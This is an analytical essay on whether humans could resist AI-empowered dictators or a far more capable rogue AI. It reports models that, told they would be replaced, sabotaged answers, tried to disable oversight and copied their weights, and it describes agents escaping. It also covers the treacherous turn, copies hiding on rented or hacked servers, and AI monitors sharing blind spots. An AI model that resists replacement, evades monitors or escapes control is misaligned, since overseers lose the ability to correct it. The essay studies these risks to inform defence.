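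Rulers may still want consent even if they can do without it. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* describes how modern autocrats hold rigged elections to look legitimate. Rulers also need the people around them, because somebody has to control the AI. A dictator's ministers and relatives could conspire to take over the machines. This limits the dictator's power, but it helps the public only if the ministers want its support. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because they can't easily use people to control it at the same time.

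Rulers' dependence on foreigners may be the most useful source of leverage their opponents have left. Very few countries can make advanced chips, so most rulers with automated police would need parts and software from abroad. The peace researcher Johan Galtung described a "great chain of nonviolence", in which people with no leverage over their oppressor appeal to someone who has it. That could be an engineer at the foreign company that updates a dictator's drones. This approach would work badly against the United States or China, which have frontier AI developers of their own.

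### Early or late?

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make resistance harder as it spreads. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that they and similar writers treat people as onlookers. In his view, societies interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, as the Luddites did. The workers who now stand to lose are often skilled professionals who can organise well. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, and he expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to soften job losses than the United States.

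He is surely right that people will react, but a revolt can fail. His argument matters most if they react in time, and the model shows why they might. Suppose that from next year automated police will cut the chance of a successful revolt to 10%, so that the elite can leave people only 7% of income. Over ten years, people who do nothing get 40% in the first year and 7% in each of the other nine, an average of about 10%. If they revolt now and win, they get 70% every year. Revolt this year is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 15%, whereas the threshold would be 57% if automated police were not coming.

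This reasoning resembles that of de Garis's Terrans, who attack because waiting makes them weaker. A government that expects a revolt may attack first, and people who overestimate the speed of automation could lose a decent life for nothing. Where courts and elections still work, people can use their present strength at much lower risk by voting and striking for lasting protections.

Resistance to a ruler with obedient AI is probably stronger early than late, but this depends on several assumptions:

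- AI replaces people in the police and army as well as in the economy. If it replaces only workers, strikes lose their force but soldiers can still change sides.
- The machines obey whoever controls them, and nobody manages to make them refuse unlawful orders.
- Protections that people win early survive later, as Norway's democracy survived oil.

The first two seem more likely than not if AI keeps improving and governments do nothing to prevent them. The third is much less certain, because a constitution also needs somebody to enforce it.

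People have the most leverage before AI does much of the work, which is also when they have the least reason to use that leverage. Few have lost their jobs to AI so far, and most police officers are still human. If a parliament ruled today that only a human officer may use force against a crowd, the police would have to change almost nothing. Once machines made up half of the police force, the same law would mean dismantling the force, and the government would be much harder to persuade.

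## Whether people could stop a far more capable AI

A rogue AI would lack some of the weaknesses of a dictator with automated police, who can still fall ill, lose a war or face a rival in his own family. The AI cannot fall ill, and there is nobody behind it for its opponents to bribe or frighten. Nobody has yet fought an AI far more capable than people, so the evidence consists of arguments, comparisons with human wars and a few exercises. Most of the disagreement is about how much the AI would still need from people when the conflict began.

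### Why people might lose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the pessimistic case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for world domination, so any attempt to stop an AI that has one fails by definition. The important question is whether people could stop an AI before it got that far.

Bostrom thought a capable AI would have good reason to cooperate until it could win. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints his scenario. Over some decades, self-driving cars crash less and military robots kill fewer bystanders as their software improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system in isolation, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. They release it, and once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The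 tests don't reveal the danger because a friendly AI and a hostile AI waiting for its chance would behave the same way.

Real AI systems have been much less patient than the one Bostrom imagined. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers told models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, and copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 had no prospect of defeating anyone either. These failures are useful warnings that Bostrom's patient AI would never have given. But developers train away the misbehaviour they catch, which may improve a model's behaviour or may just make it better at hiding misbehaviour.

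Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI would not even need to be cleverer than people, because there could be so many copies of it. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has trained one can run a great many copies on the same computers. His estimate is for human-level AI that arrives around 2036:

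1. Training the model takes 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years.
4. It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each.

The AI's copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1, and would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money and rent more computers.

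Some of these inputs now look too high. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4 in 2025, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. That much computation would run only about 160,000 copies for a year if each needed as much computing power as he assumed. But he may have overestimated that too. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, or fragment of a word, so his 10¹⁴ operations a second would produce 500 tokens a second. If each copy produced five tokens a second, a little faster than people speak, the computation used to train Grok 4 would run about 16 million copies for a year.

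In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, though the slower physical world may hold them back. Two million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of 20 million people, far fewer than Karnofsky's 300 million but about nine years earlier.

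However, 20 million AI copies running in a few buildings with known addresses would be vulnerable. Karnofsky acknowledges that people could unplug the servers, but argues that the copies would first find somewhere safe to run. Human allies might rent computers for them, or the copies might use a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. He doubts that rationing AI would remove the danger, because a single escaped copy could multiply on any computers it could rent or hack.

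Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more certain that people would lose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. An ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. In the book's story, an AI called Sable secretly releases a disease, and people hand more and more work and computing power to AI as they try to cope. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a real conflict would also end in human extinction, though not necessarily by this path.

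The result of a conflict between people and a far more capable AI would depend on what each side had at the start, as well as on ability. People start with nearly all the land, weapons and power stations. In chess, the two sides normally start with equal armies, but a grandmaster with plenty of time would probably beat the chess engine Stockfish if it had to start without its queen.

### What intelligence can't replace

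Power stations need fuel, spare parts and staff. If a rogue AI killed everyone today, most of the electricity grid would fail within weeks, and the AI would fail with it. It would also need new chips as the old ones wore out, and these come from a few factories that buy materials and machines from all over the world. Until an AI could run all this with robots, it would have to keep a lot of people alive and working, and those people could refuse to work.

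Physical work limits how much an AI would gain from thinking faster. Suppose that a robot factory takes two years to build, with one year of planning and one year of pouring concrete and installing machines. An AI that plans 100 times as fast would still need just over a year, and more intelligence would get it below a year only if it found a quicker way to build. Hacking involves almost no physical work, so such delays give people much less protection against it.

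Prediction has limits too. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors keep growing. If they double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times as accurate (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Politics and war are probably somewhat like this, so a plan that requires 50 people to react exactly as expected is likely to fail, whoever makes it. But good strategists avoid such plans and adjust as they go, and a rogue AI would only have to do this better than governments do.

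The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for human control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think people should worry more about power, meaning the ability to change the world, than about intelligence. People today have about the same brains as people in the Stone Age, but they are much more powerful because they have better technology and institutions. AI could extend human power in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI for important work, which would leave time to develop controls, such as giving each system access only to what it needs. They also doubt that any AI could greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

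Experiments can partly test their claim about persuasion. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people online. When it had a few personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Changing someone's opinion about school uniforms is much easier than getting a guard to open a gate, but an AI that can talk to a million guards needs only a few to agree. I trust the claim about slow adoption least, because a company that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose business to a competitor that doesn't.

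People might also have AI on their side. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested in a 2007 talk that AI systems could police each other under a shared constitution, since people would be too slow to do it. Karnofsky replies to such arguments that a balance of power between AI systems doesn't help if they all have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with each other. How well AI systems could police each other also depends heavily on whether they share the same flaws. If five AI monitors each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss only one attack in 100,000. But if a single company trained them all in the same way, they may all miss the same one in ten.

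Rivalry between AI systems could also endanger people. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that an AI faction gains strength by waiting but risks letting another strike first. A faction might attack sooner if it could count on human allies.

In a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that any single project could get far enough ahead to overpower the rest of the world unless its abilities jumped suddenly. He reasoned that if a team with a budget of $1 billion became 1,000 times as productive, it would have the equivalent of $1 trillion a year, less than the world then spent on its armed forces. At 10,000 times, it would have $10 trillion, or about an eighth of the world economy. AI companies have since grown much larger, and one with a budget of $100 billion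 would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach $10 trillion. Despite his doubts about a single project, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023.

To become much more capable, a rogue AI might have to build a successor, and like its own developers, it could not be sure that the AI it built would share its goals. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that decides this is too risky and flees instead. People would then face an opponent at roughly their own level and would know it existed, which is a much better position than the one Bostrom describes.

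### RAND's worst cases

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear war, published several studies of what a hostile AI could do and how governments could respond. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, led the study on extinction and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that no one could find a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, but not whether it would try.

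The researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 in existence. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, though industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers judged extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about. An AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed.

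This is only mildly reassuring, because defeating humanity would be much easier than wiping it out. Eight hundred thousand survivors scattered across islands and mountains could not take back the world. Vermeer opposes shutting AI down because people care a great deal about its benefits. But a moratorium would only delay those benefits, and his team, sceptical of such forecasts, did not estimate how likely extinction is.

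In a later paper, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined last resorts against an AI that had already spread around the world. He chose methods that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice:

| Last resort | What it might do | Costs and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Damage electronics and power grids | Perhaps 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land; other nuclear states might retaliate |
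| Shutting down the internet | Slow the AI's spread and coordination | Severe harm to finance, public safety and other services; probably incomplete; the AI survives |
| Specialised AI that hunts the rogue or competes with it for computers | Weaken or remove it | Still speculative; people might lose control of this AI too |

Vermeer found none of them reliable. The nuclear option might even help the AI, because data centres provide some shielding, while people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight back. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. His results therefore apply to a very late stage of the conflict and are a strong reason to plan for earlier stages.

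In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND study, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how officials might react. They ran an exercise four times in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers after a global cyberattack. In the second round, set about a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive had carried out the attack. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible.

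The designers of the exercise had decided how far the AI had spread, so some of that pessimism came from their choice. The disagreement over whom to blame is more informative, because the players produced it themselves. The players wanted faster analysis of attacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan written before any crisis. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that such defences would also work against people who used AI to seize power, which is another good reason to pay for them.

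### Conquistadors and insurgents

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) treats this as a precedent for a small force defeating a much larger society. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to leave the capital to fight other Spaniards. He beat them and recruited the survivors, then lost the capital and much of his army. He took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city already considering rebellion against the Aztecs, and launched a general uprising from there. Smallpox killed many of the capital's defenders.

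Of Cortés's advantages over the Aztecs, human divisions would carry over best to an AI. Some members of the 2014 reading group objected that local rebels had done much of the fighting for Cortés. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI would have such help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. Disease carries over in part, because an AI can't get sick but would lose workers it still needed. Cortés had also learned a lot about conquest in the Caribbean, while the Aztecs had never met Europeans. An AI could know the history of every human war, but people have had more warning than the Aztecs did, because they have imagined wars with machines since Samuel Butler.

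The Spaniards could live on local food, whereas a rogue AI would at first depend on electricity that its enemies produced. A list of famous conquests also leaves out the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose Spanish force Cortés had defeated on the coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. The examples of Cortés and Pizarro therefore show that small forces can win, but not how often.

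Insurgents offer a more hopeful comparison. They are the weaker side, as people would be against a far more capable AI, and they sometimes win. Ivan Arreguín-Toft found in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) that the much weaker side won under a third of unequal wars between 1800 and 1998, but more than half of those after 1950. The Taliban fought the United States and its allies for 20 years and took Kabul in 2021 as the last American troops were leaving.

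Insurgents usually win by convincing the stronger side that the war isn't worth continuing, as the political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975. A foreign power can go home when its voters tire of casualties. A rogue AI would have no voters and no home to go back to, and it might expect defeat to end all its plans. The Taliban also had refuges in Pakistan and could hide among civilians whom their enemies were supposed to spare. Humanity as a whole would have no outside refuge, and an AI might have no reason to spare anybody. It could also capture the surveillance systems governments had built to watch their own people.

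Like the insurgents, people resisting an AI could do cheap damage to expensive things. Power lines run for thousands of miles, and nobody can guard all of them. As long as an AI relied on them, a few scattered groups could cause it serious trouble.

### Three stages

The chance of stopping a rogue AI therefore changes a great deal over time:

| | Before it exists | While it depends on people | After it doesn't |
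|---|---|---|---|
| Would people notice the danger? | Yes, in general, but not which model will be the dangerous one | Perhaps not, since the AI has reason to seem obedient | Probably, unless daily life stays pleasant |
| Would they agree to act? | Only with difficulty | Probably after an obvious attack | Yes, if it threatens everyone |
| Could they act? | Yes, through laws, permits and chips | Yes, at a rising cost | Hardly |
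| Who might side with the AI? | Its builders and investors | Also its customers, and people it pays or deceives | People who expect it to win |

Before a dangerous system exists, its opponents have to defeat only other people, who have money and lawyers but no superhuman abilities. They can also recover from a mistake, because a government can lift a moratorium that was unnecessary. But nobody knows when this stage ends, because a developer might train a dangerous model, see it behave well in tests and put it on sale.

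As long as the AI depends on people, they can still stop it if they notice the problem, agree on what to do and act in time. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 34%. Noticing might be the hardest, since OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped in July, and those agents weren't especially clever. Agreement could also be slow, because the company would probably call the first incident a bug, and the government might suspect a foreign enemy, as RAND's players did.

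Shutting down AI becomes more disruptive as it takes on more work. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Suddenly switching off the AI that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on would be far worse, and officials would hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. They would find it easier if they had already practised running these services without AI.

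Some people would object to a shutdown out of affection for the AI. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. GPT-4o didn't organise the complaints, but a more capable system could encourage its admirers. It could also find supporters among people whose worldview already favours AI successors. Many more people might disbelieve the government's reasons for a shutdown. A rogue AI wouldn't need majority support, because a few administrators with the right passwords would be more useful to it than a large number of ordinary supporters.

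One test of whether AI still depends on people is whether its machines could keep running, repair themselves and make replacements if everyone stopped working for a year. Today they plainly could not. Once they could, strikes and boycotts would be useless, and sabotage would probably only slow the AI down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control gradually while their lives got better, and a comfortable population might never find a reason to revolt.

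### Why both sides might attack first

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, use a simple game to study AI systems that are strong enough to have some chance against people but still risk something by fighting. Each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means switching the AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. The numbers measure how much each side gets of what it wants:

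| | The AI attacks | The AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI is going to ignore people, they get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If it is going to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving it alone. So people do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A limited attack doesn't solve the problem, because the victim could recover and retaliate, so each side tries to destroy the other. De Garis's Terrans attacked first for similar reasons, though their targets were other humans.

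The result depends on assuming that attacking an unprepared opponent has a high payoff. If the attacker's payoff were only 2,500, perhaps because the victim could still do a lot of damage, each side would prefer peace as long as it trusted the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threats of punishment don't help in their game, since an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose. They also reject a simple right not to be switched off, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as the AI grew stronger, and people would lose whatever the AI gained from it. They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. For example, an AI might supply a cancer cure in return for computing time. Each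 deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, both sides would gain from it, and a war would end all future deals.

Their game can be extended to test this. Suppose that future trade is worth 4,000 to each side, a number chosen for illustration. Lasting peace is now worth 7,000, which beats the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, because 1,000 is more than nothing. If q is the chance that the other side attacks, staying peaceful is better only if

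(1 − q) × 7,000 > (1 − q) × 5,000 + q × 1,000

This holds when q is below two-thirds. If trade is worth only 2,500, q must be below one-third. Trade therefore makes peace possible, and more valuable trade makes it more stable, but two sides that are frightened enough will still fight.

The larger problem is that the numbers change as the AI improves. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent that trades while it is weak and takes what it wants by force once it can. Salib and Goldstein reply that, because of comparative advantage, people may have something to sell for longer than most expect. If an AI's time is worth $1,000 an hour, a job that takes it one minute costs it about $17, so it saves money by paying a person $10 to do the job in an hour.

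Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that people can live on what they earn. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and about three million by 1960. Horses could still work, but much of that work no longer paid for their feed. An AI that wanted the land and energy people use might likewise judge that human workers weren't worth their upkeep. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI and accept that law might do little about a system that could reliably overpower everyone.

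Giving AI systems property rights might also bring that system closer. An AI that could legally buy power stations and robot factories would need people less each year. People who saw this coming would have a reason to attack while they still could, which is what the rights were meant to prevent. A law could forbid AI systems to own such assets, but they might find human partners to own the assets for them. The proposal to grant property rights would also meet strong opposition in the American states that have passed laws against AI personhood.

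The game also treats humanity as one player. In practice, companies that made money from trading with an AI would lobby against shutting it down. This would help keep the peace if the AI was harmless, but if it was waiting for a chance to act against humanity, the companies would be its most useful allies, even if they sincerely believed they were defending a good customer.
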